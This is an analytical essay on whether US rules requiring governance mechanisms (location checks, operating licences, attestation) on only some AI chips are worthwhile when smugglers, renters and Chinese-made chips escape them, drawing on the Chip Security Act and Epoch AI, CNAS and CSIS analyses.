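# Whether Governing Only Some AI Chips Is Worthwhile When Users Can Switch or Evade

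## What the mechanisms do and how compute escapes them

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs; others include Google's TPUs and the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022. Some legislators and researchers want to go further and require governance mechanisms on such chips. A governance mechanism is a feature of the chip, of its firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) or of the checks around it that lets an outside party verify or limit where the chip operates and what it does.

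An American rule requiring these mechanisms would not cover every AI chip. Smugglers move chips to places where the rule cannot be enforced, older chips lack the mechanisms, and Chinese manufacturers are not subject to American law. Researchers disagree about whether a rule with these gaps is worth having. Some argue that it would still cover most of the world's frontier compute, the computing power behind the most advanced AI models. Others expect the users who matter most to switch entirely to chips it does not cover.

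### Why chips are a point of control

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI model's inputs for a government to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm for free and send it abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them, two owners cannot have the same one at once, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so a serious project is hard to hide and hard to supply by smuggling a few chips at a time.

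A handful of companies design competitive AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with power over those firms can attach a condition to nearly every advanced chip they sell, but not to chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce.

### Three mechanisms

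Location verification by signal timing begins with a landmark, a server whose position the verifier knows and trusts. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key its maker stored inside it and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* km of the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, a round trip of at least 13 milliseconds. Additional landmarks narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

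Response time sets only an upper limit on a chip's distance from a landmark. Busy networks add delay, and a cheat can add more, so a chip can easily look farther away than it is. It can look nearer only if another device closer to the landmark answers with a copy of its key. Someone who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, for example, can use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for it. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

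Its precision is about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, but mostly good enough for an export rule, which usually depends on which country a chip is in. The same article notes a more awkward limit, which is that timing does not show who is using the chip.

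An operating licence works like a prepaid meter. The maker builds a counter and the public key of a licensing authority into the chip. The authority then issues a signed message that grants one named chip a period of use (90 days, say) or a quantity of computation. The chip checks the signature, sets the counter and counts down. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows drastically until it receives a new licence. The authority can attach any condition to renewal, such as a recent location check or the identity of the customer. A smuggled chip subject only to location checks keeps computing even when it fails them, whereas a licensed chip stops or slows once its licence runs out, unless its new owner finds a way around the counter. Operating licences for AI chips are still only a proposal, and they are unpopular with buyers because whoever holds the signing key can switch off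 other people's data centres.

Attestation is a signed report of what a chip runs. As the chip starts up, each layer of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with its private key, and a verifier compares them with those of approved software. Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, so the verifier can detect tampered firmware. Attestation exists today, though Nvidia supports it only on its two recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. It covers firmware and settings. A limit on training would need a trustworthy report that a chip spent last month training a model of a certain size, and that kind of report is still a research project.

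Location verification also exists as a product. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require every neocloud (a firm that rents out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of such chips, which Nvidia sells by the million. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which models it includes or what happens to an operator that refuses.

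### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon put something similar into law. The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require one technique, location verification, on advanced chips (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 according to a bill tracker (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Chipmakers had opposed the bill, although Nvidia privately told one of the bill's backers that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

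The committee's version of the bill is looser than the original. It gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days and counts physical inspections as a mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it at length. In June the bill's sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a closely related text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the scheme in full.

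The rule would apply to chips and computers in the existing US export categories for advanced computing, and to functional equivalents, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It would not cover ordinary central processors or network switches. The duty would begin when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and the text expressly exempts chips in the United States. A chip already in a foreign data centre would seem to stay outside the rule until someone re-exports or transfers it.

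Commerce could satisfy the requirement with any of the following, and could choose differently for different regions and companies:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks by signal timing through a trusted landmark server;
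- another method, or a combination, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

"Attestation" in this list means a company's statement about its inventory, not the signed report from a chip. A US company would also have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. So a large American cloud company with its own data centers in Malaysia might only have to file paperwork, while a local competitor has to respond to pings. Rehman, who claims no legal training, sensibly objects that the first option calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would let an operator who knows the date hide violations beforehand.

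Under the June text, Commerce would have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment and proposed regulations within 270. The final rule and the requirement itself would be due within a year, or by December 2027 if the president signs in December 2026. A second assessment, of stronger mechanisms, would be due two years after enactment. Commerce could then choose whether to require those mechanisms and would have up to two more years to do so, which means a stronger requirement might arrive around the end of 2030 if Commerce adopts one.

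The Act does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip refuse to work outside a permitted area. The Act also does not order any location check that would need physical changes to hardware. This wording does not forbid kill switches, and the same list leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged, but Congress plainly does not have in mind an operating licence of the kind described above. The Act provides for detection and reporting, so when a chip fails its check, officials may learn of it and may punish the exporter, but the chip keeps running.

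Even the reporting requirement is unsettled. In the committee's version, the final rule must require companies to tell Commerce's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, when a check fails or someone has tampered with a chip. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Either way, the bureau would have few people to follow up on the reports. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to add work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

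The June text also provides for the possibility that buyers will switch to rival chips. Each year Commerce would have to assess how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and Commerce's other export powers could not deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule.

The Act now depends on the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add three China-focused export measures to the bill in July. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report carried in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026)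 reported on 4 December that his was the last approval the measures needed and that negotiators expected to release the package within days. Until they release the text, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure which version of the reporting duty survived.

The two companion measures deal with gaps that tracking cannot close. As Faisal describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the foreign machines that China could use to make its own advanced chips.

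### Coverage and leakage

A covered chip is one that a rule requires to carry a mechanism; other chips are uncovered because of their maker, age or performance. Coverage is the share of compute, not the share of chips, that runs on chips with a working mechanism. Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Compute is normally measured here in 8-bit operations per second, so a chip that performs twice as many as an H100 counts as two.

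Leakage is compute that escapes the rule. Some escapes through diversion, the unauthorised movement of covered chips to users or places, including by smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to senators on 3 December that smugglers are moving computers with his company's chips into China. Diversion is the form of leakage that the Chip Security Act addresses.

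Remote use means renting covered chips over the internet while they stay where they are allowed to be, so a location check correctly passes. The Commerce Department responded with a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires data centres abroad to have a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the rule counts points as the export regulations do (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits per operation), an H100 scores just under 16,000 and the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers really are. Nvidia has reportedly begun to demand customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates chips to them.

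Substitution is switching from covered to uncovered chips. No mechanism can register it, because the chips in question have none.

In a hypothetical world with 700 AI chips, the rule covers 300, which deliver 2.5 H100-equivalents each, or 750 in all. Another 100 are older chips from before the rule, at 1 each, and the remaining 300 are foreign chips, at 0.5 each. The total is 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the rule covers 43 per cent of the chips but 75 per cent of the compute.

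Now add a determined actor, a user with the motive and resources to avoid the mechanism at high cost, such as a state-backed AI programme. It wants 200 H100-equivalents and collects them like this:

| Route | Chips | H100-equivalents | Result of a location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 20 covered | 50 | Missing or failed |
| Remote use | 16 covered | 40 | Passed |
| Substitution | 220 foreign | 110 | No check exists |

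The smugglers have cut the 20 diverted chips off from the landmark servers, so the mechanism on those chips no longer works. Coverage drops only from 75 to 70 per cent, even though the actor has all the compute it wanted. The only trace is 20 missing replies. Operating licences would do better here. The 50 diverted H100-equivalents would stop working when the current licence expired, and the actor would also lose the 40 it rents if renewal depended on the customer's identity. Nothing a government could build into the covered chips would affect the remaining 110.

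A rule with low coverage can also stop the actor. Suppose the rule applies only to the 100 newest chips, which supply 250 H100-equivalents, so that it covers 25 per cent of the world's compute. Suppose also that the actor needs its 200 H100-equivalents to work together as one machine, and that only the newest chips have fast enough connections for this. If those chips carry operating licences that withstand tampering, and the authority checks who the customers are, the actor cannot carry out its plan.

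## The case that partial coverage is worth having

Supporters of governance mechanisms make two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that if mechanisms cover enough of the world's compute, the people a rule targets cannot get enough for their project. The modest claim is that mechanisms delay those people, cost them money and expose them, even if they eventually get the chips. Four arguments favour partial coverage, and most support the modest claim better than the strong one.

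### Few makers and few owners

Aarne, Fist and Withers made the original argument from supply-chain concentration in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless it had current firmware and, where a rule calls for one, a valid operating licence. The supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a few allied countries, so "only a small number of countries would need to coordinate" to put the module on all of those chips. Besides the United States, they chiefly meant Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

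Later data support the claim that AI compute is concentrated among a few chip designers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, including legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips as well as Huawei's. Huawei's own share must therefore be smaller, and American designs must provide about 95 per cent or more of the compute Epoch tracks, though Epoch tracks only five designers and omits smaller Chinese ones. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, notes that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) run mainly on Nvidia, Google and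 Amazon chips. A rule for all new American-designed chips would reach nearly everything those developers add.

Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These are the "hyperscalers" that run the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. A regulator could account for most of the world's AI compute by dealing with these five companies.

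Those five are also among the least likely companies to smuggle chips. The value of covering them depends on whom the rule targets. If governments want to enforce a limit on large training runs, a use that CNAS foresaw, then the hyperscalers and their tenants are the companies that matter, and concentration supports the strong claim. If the target is a foreign state's AI programme, high coverage in Virginia or Iowa doesn't stop that state from getting chips elsewhere.

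A rule for exports alone would cover far less. The Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, where most chips stay. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of compute, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips.

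At those rates, an export rule could reach at most 22 per cent of new compute. Its defenders can fairly reply that exported chips are most at risk of diversion, so this small share may account for most of the problem. The exemption still leaves a gap, because a smuggler can buy exempt chips in the United States and ship them abroad without declaring the export. Makers could close that gap by building the feature into every chip they sell, which may well be simpler than keeping two versions.

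CNAS recommended starting with exports. In its plan, makers would first put a firmware version of the operating licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show permanent evidence of tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit, and the chips after those would resist tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure the hardware adequately. The security features on commercial chips are not generally built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Until makers finish that work, the concentration of the industry is a much better guide to how many chips could carry a mechanism than to how many mechanisms would survive an attack.

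### How fast new chips replace old ones

Any rule that requires a governance mechanism in AI chips will start with a large stock of existing chips that lack it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, regards this as a real limitation "but not a fatal one". He argues that a rule "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", and that governed chips will become a larger share of the total as compute grows. He compares this with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and with the phase-out of leaded petrol. Both set stricter standards for new production and allowed a transition of several years.

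If the world's stock of compute grows quickly, chips made before a rule takes effect soon become a small share of it. Suppose the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and every new chip carries a working mechanism from the day the rule starts. A stock of 100 becomes 250 after one year, and the old chips make up 40 per cent of it. After two years the stock is 625 and the old chips make up 16 per cent. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, old chips make up 1/*g*ᵗ of it after *t* years.

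A growth factor of 2.5 is reasonable for the total stock of AI compute, though the best-known figure of that size measures growth in sales. Epoch AI found that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The stock's growth rate approaches that of sales only after sales have grown at the same rate for some years, and until then it can be higher or lower. The stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and Epoch expected it to grow two to three times a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent figure of 2.6 times in a year. Old chips would make up half of the stock after one year and a quarter after two if it only doubled each year, or a third and then a ninth if it tripled.

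The sum also ignores retirements, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* judges that they have little effect on the total. Counting them would raise the share the rule covers, because the chips that wear out first are mostly uncovered.

Uncovered production reduces coverage more. If a share *u* of new compute has no mechanism, the uncovered share of the stock after *t* years is *u* + (1 − *u*)/*g*ᵗ. The second term shrinks every year but *u* stays constant, so coverage can never rise above 1 − *u*. Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so setting *u* at 5 per cent of world production leaves some room for other Chinese makers. For an export rule, *u* is about 80 per cent, made up of the 78 per cent that stays in the United States and a little for Chinese production.

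| Rule | New compute without a mechanism | Uncovered stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips, everywhere | 0% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| All new chips except Chinese ones | 5% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Exported chips only | 80% | 88% | 83% | 81% |

So if the aim is to cover most of the world's compute, the margin argument works well for a rule on all new American designs but hardly at all for the bill in Congress.

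Even in the favourable rows, the uncovered *share* of compute falls but the uncovered *amount* does not. Suppose a rule takes effect at the end of 2027, about when the Chip Security Act's requirement would be due. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 will have grown to 125 million by then, all without a mandatory mechanism. Two years later, those 125 million would be only 16 per cent of the stock, but they would still be more than six times all the AI compute that existed in 2025 and about 70 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

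Whether that matters depends on what an evader needs. Someone trying to keep pace with the leading laboratories needs a decent share of a rapidly growing total, and ageing chips become less useful for that over time, but someone who needs a fixed amount of compute for one dangerous capability can use old chips for as long as the chips run. The problem of this second kind of user gets worse with time, because better algorithms reduce the hardware that a given capability requires. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) makes this point about export controls in general. The margin argument therefore supports prevention only for projects that must stay near the frontier.

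The comparison with the ozone layer fails for the same reason. Damage from ozone-depleting chemicals adds up across all users, so a rule that removes 84 per cent of emissions prevents roughly 84 per cent of the new harm, but the harm from AI may come from a single user with enough chips. Also, every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, whereas Huawei is unlikely to follow an American chip rule voluntarily.

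The arithmetic strongly supports starting early, because each year of delay multiplies the stock of uncovered chips by about 2.5. CNAS pointed out that governments need not use the features as soon as makers build them in, so a government could require the hardware now and decide later which conditions to attach. Gomes adds that makers might be able to retrofit some functions to existing chips. The obvious candidate is a location check that needs only new firmware.

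Fast turnover also makes coverage depend heavily on the newest chips. At this growth rate, the chips sold in the latest year always make up 60 per cent of the stock. If attackers find a flaw in that generation that firmware cannot repair, most of the coverage could be lost.

### What evasion costs

Evading export controls is cheap today, so even an imperfect mechanism should make some difference. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators can take years to uncover it and add it to the Commerce Department's list of barred buyers. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before the chips went to China.

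Location verification would have flagged the chips soon after they left Malaysia, when they failed their checks or stopped replying, though it would not have blocked that purchase or that shipment. The exporter would have known that 2,400 chips were missing, and would have had a delivery address and the name of a reseller. The smuggler had to fool the inspectors only once, but to fool the signal checks he would have had to extract the chips' keys and fake every later check. CNAS expects such checks to "detect and deter" smuggling and to show officials which countries and companies resell chips, so that they can tighten controls on those alone.

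This first buyer still has his chips. The benefit comes with the next order, when the reseller has lost its supplier or the exporter asks harder questions. It depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few staff, acting on the reports.

Higher prices hinder some evaders much more than others. A buyer with $1 billion could get 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price in Epoch's data. If smugglers charged 50 per cent extra, the same money would buy about 27,000. If a mechanism made smuggling harder and the surcharge rose to 100 per cent, it would buy 20,000. These surcharges are invented for the example. Losing a quarter of its compute to the mechanism could ruin a start-up's plans, but a state could make up the loss by increasing its budget by a third.

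An evader can't easily make up for delays by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A rival growing at that rate doubles its computing power every six months, so chips that reach the evader six months late are worth half as much relative to the rival's total as they would have been on time. A modest delay to every shipment would keep the evader permanently behind, though it would still progress.

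Smuggling is also harder at a large scale. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each chip in the Malaysian case was equivalent to one H100, a smuggler would need more than 700 such shipments to match that total, and every shipment involves people who can make mistakes or talk. But scale was not much of a barrier before mechanisms were in place. By Epoch AI's median estimate, which excludes compute rented abroad, smugglers had moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. To deter smuggling at that scale, a mechanism would have to make large operations much riskier than they have been.

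Gomes judges a mechanism by whether it "meaningfully raises the cost and complexity of evasion" compared with having none, and notes that door locks do not prevent every burglary. This is the right test for the modest claim that partial coverage is better than none, and location verification would probably pass it. Preventing evasion is harder, because the mechanism must make evasion cost more than the evader is willing to pay or delay it until the chips would no longer be useful.

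### Several controls at once

Some of the support for layering several partial controls comes from a sceptic of chip controls. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail, because smugglers get around them and better algorithms make up for missing hardware. It predicts that people will circumvent "any single point of control" and proposes combining limits on training compute, restrictions on who may run which queries on a finished model and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three at once would be "significantly harder and more resource intensive".

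Controls that an evader must pass one after another can be useful together even if none of them is very good alone. Suppose there are three, and an evader has an even chance of beating each. If the chances are independent, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. For example, the buyer of a smuggled chip with an operating licence might have to satisfy the seller's customer check, then hide the chip's move from the location check, then defeat the licence.

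Real controls are seldom independent. A shell company with clean paperwork may satisfy both the chip seller and the cloud provider, and an attacker who extracts a chip's key may defeat its location check as well as its attestation. An evader's odds of success are therefore better than one in eight, perhaps much better.

The odds favor the evader when they can choose between routes such as diversion, remote use and substitution. If three routes each independently have an even chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is seven in eight. Another control on diverted chips does little to stop someone who can rent the same chips legally in Malaysia, so the Commerce Department's November rule on renting to Chinese companies may add more to the value of location checks than improving the checks would. A government that wants to prevent evasion has to put controls on every route.

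On-chip mechanisms can also make other controls work better. Gomes sorts the possible safeguards into hardware, software, institutions and legal liability, and for sanctions evasion he pairs on-chip mechanisms with export enforcement and penalties for suppliers, intermediaries and careless compute providers. A missed location check alone does not stop a chip from running, and penalties have little effect if nobody can tell which reseller lost the chips. Together they give resellers a reason to refuse suspicious orders, an obstacle that even a rich evader cannot remove simply by spending more.

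Gomes also warns that excessively strict rules raise compliance costs and "push users toward ungoverned alternatives", so each added layer can reduce coverage. He would start with a small set of rules. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a threshold, tie the most capable models to registered installations so that nobody can copy them freely, and check in periodically. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some capability but not shut down at once. These rules are designed mostly to make large uses of compute visible, which serves the modest claim, and would not restrict what anyone trains. Gomes would add stricter ones only as trust in the system grows.

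All these layers apply to chips, clouds and models from the United States or cooperating countries. If a programme trains its own model on Huawei chips, layering can at most close the other routes and leave it with whatever chips Chinese factories can supply.

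## The case that determined actors will switch completely

Many sceptics reject governing only some AI chips because a programme can train on Huawei chips instead. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer responding to the CNAS proposal and a similar one from the think tank RAND, argued that "there is no protection at all" unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export controls carries a mechanism. His reason was that an adversary will take the shortest path to the compute it needs.

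Taken literally, this claim implies that governing 99 per cent of AI chips is worth no more than governing 1 per cent. That sounds wrong, but a serious argument about who ends up using which chips supports it.

### Who stays and who leaves

A mechanism never gets in the way of most users. A hospital in Lisbon that trains a model to read scans will pass every location check and renew every licence, so it has little reason to put up with worse chips. A weapons programme that expects a refusal has a very good reason. If both can choose, the hospital stays and the weapons programme leaves. Average coverage hardly moves, because the programme is a tiny part of world demand. Step by step, the argument is:

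1. A mechanism can restrict or expose only the users of chips that carry it.
2. Users whom it would never refuse lose little by staying, while users whom it would refuse stand to lose their project.
3. The users whom it would refuse know this in advance and can choose other chips.
4. Enough uncovered compute is available to them for what they want to do.
5. So they will run on uncovered chips, and the mechanism will reach none of them, however high its average coverage.

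Premise 4 matters most to the argument. The other premises are close to true for any rule that a government publishes before enforcing it, but whether premise 4 holds depends on how many uncovered chips exist, how good they are and how much computing power the project needs.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and a rule covers 95 per cent of them, leaving 1 million uncovered. Three programmes that the rule targets need 200,000 each. If they can outbid other users or commandeer their chips, all three can run on uncovered chips. At 97 per cent coverage, the remaining 600,000 are just enough for all three. At 98 per cent only two programmes can go ahead, and above 99 per cent none can. Raising coverage from 50 to 97 per cent would therefore stop none of these programmes, but another two or three points would stop them all. If each programme needed 1 million H100-equivalents instead,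 95 per cent coverage would already leave room for only one.

The incentive to switch also depends on the mechanism. A location check gives the owner of a smuggled chip little reason to switch, but an operating licence gives a strong one because it can stop the chip from working. So the mechanisms that would most hurt a determined actor that kept using governed chips are also the most likely to make it switch.

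Nvidia's Jensen Huang has used a version of this argument to defend selling chips to China. In a CNN interview in July 2025, he argued that the Chinese military would not build on American technology because access "could be, of course, limited at any time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. On this view, the possibility of a future cut-off is enough to drive the military away. Huang also asserted premise 4, that China already had plenty of computing capacity, and cited its many home-built supercomputers. That is weak evidence, because a country can have many supercomputers for physics and weather and still be short of AI chips. He also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since China had provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's sales in its latest fiscal year, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing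 trip* (2025).

A government can also make the choice for its users. *Export Controls*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that Nvidia had licences to ship limited quantities of its H200 chip to China but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments soon, because both the American and Chinese governments were restricting them. If Beijing moves harmless users off American chips along with the military, the two groups are less neatly sorted by the chips they use. Premise 4 also becomes harder to satisfy, because the military programme must then share the uncovered chips with every Chinese internet company, unless the state gives it priority.

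### Whether one programme can gather enough

The best support for premise 4 comes from Barath Harithas, who argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the state would do just that. He thinks the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match its American rivals, rather than how many chips each country has, which is what analysts usually compare.

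His figures were projections for the end of 2025, apparently made around the end of 2024, since he treats that year's final totals as still to come. He expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. (One of his headings gives 4.8 million, but the parts listed under it add up to 4.6.) The American chips were also better, so the gap in compute would be wider than the gap in numbers. But the leading American training runs he had in mind used about 100,000 GPUs, the size of the cluster Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis. That is about 2 per cent of the projected Chinese total, and a cluster of 500,000 would take 11 per cent. A country with a third as many chips could therefore equip one laboratory to the American standard if it was willing to leave the others short of chips. Harithas points to the National Unified Computing Power Network, a scheme for pooling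 compute that Beijing launched in 2022 and that is meant to work like an electricity grid.

Most of the chips Harithas counts on are American, though. Nvidia models modified for the Chinese market make up 2.7 million of the 4.6 million, and Huawei's chips only 1.9 million. Including smuggled chips and rented foreign ones, which he left out, would raise the American share further. A rule for new chips would not cover the Nvidia chips already in China, but it would cover those that China still wants to buy. If the 500,000-chip cluster used only Huawei's chips, it would take about 26 per cent of the projected supply and still be weaker than an American cluster of the same size. So Harithas makes a good case that China could gather enough chips of all kinds, but a much weaker one that it could manage with uncovered chips alone, especially as the old Nvidia chips age.

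He doesn't expect the patchwork to work for long either. In the near term, China can combine smuggled, modified and domestic chips. But training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs by his figures, and he cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. At that scale, "this hack will hit a wall", provided that scaling continues and Chinese researchers don't find a way around it with more efficient algorithms. He concludes that export controls don't need to be a perfect embargo, because they work by raising the scale at which a country can compete.

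Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that anyone who wants to match the largest laboratories may already be near the limit of the compute they can get. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, well short of what OpenAI alone was using. Pooled, those chips could still have supplied a very large training run, which takes only part of a laboratory's compute.

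For a programme with smaller aims, premise 4 is easy to satisfy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. At the speed and utilisation they assume for an H100 elsewhere in the paper, about 130 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in a month. If a specialised model of that size could help someone design a pathogen, a rule on new chips would do almost nothing to stop its training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues accept that compute governance cannot reliably reach such cases.

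### Evasion in the short and the long term

Complete switching is also the slowest way to evade a rule. Sastry and colleagues observe that in the short term, people get around export controls by smuggling chips, using chips below the controlled level, and renting compute in the cloud. Smugglers and renters still use the controlled chips, so a mechanism on those chips might expose or stop them.

In the medium and long term, denial also gives the excluded actor incentives to use larger quantities of lower-grade chips and to help build a supply chain free of American involvement. One paper calls building such a supply chain "incredibly challenging", but warns that it could eventually lead to decoupling, in which the two supply chains are wholly separate. The United States would then lose all control over that actor's chips, including any leverage it had from being able to cut off supplies later.

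It would also lose sight of them, without even a missing reply to alert it. Harithas expects China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps in aluminium smelters or industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where their electricity use would not stand out. He thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances only a year or two after they happen.

Gaming GPUs are another source of uncovered chips, and one that does not depend on China. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022. Most of the rest are useless for training large models, but the paper finds no basic technical reason why someone could not train one on many linked gaming GPUs. Doing so would reduce performance, but perhaps not enough to deter a motivated actor. Although Sastry and colleagues support compute governance, they recommend leaving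 consumer chips out of any rule, because covering them would intrude on millions of ordinary users.

### Breaking the mechanism instead

A determined actor does not have to switch if it can disable the mechanisms on its covered chips. Lennart Heim, a lead author with Sastry, discussed this risk in a 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, when he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He said getting Nvidia or TSMC to add such mechanisms would be "a huge win" because it would cover most compute. But he thought that attackers eventually break everything, at some cost, and that policymakers trusted hardware far too readily.

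Heim's example was a limit that Nvidia put on its graphics cards. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have, so the company wrote firmware that recognised Ethereum mining's distinctive pattern of memory access and slowed the card down. The limit worked for a while, but Nvidia accidentally published firmware that switched it off, hackers stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got around the limit. Nvidia was trying to detect one known algorithm, which is much easier than detecting AI training. Training has no single pattern, and a user with something to hide can alter the model to disguise it. Heim warned that if the United States relied on such a limit to sell China powerful chips and someone defeated it, the mechanism would be "worthless" and China would have the chips' full performance.

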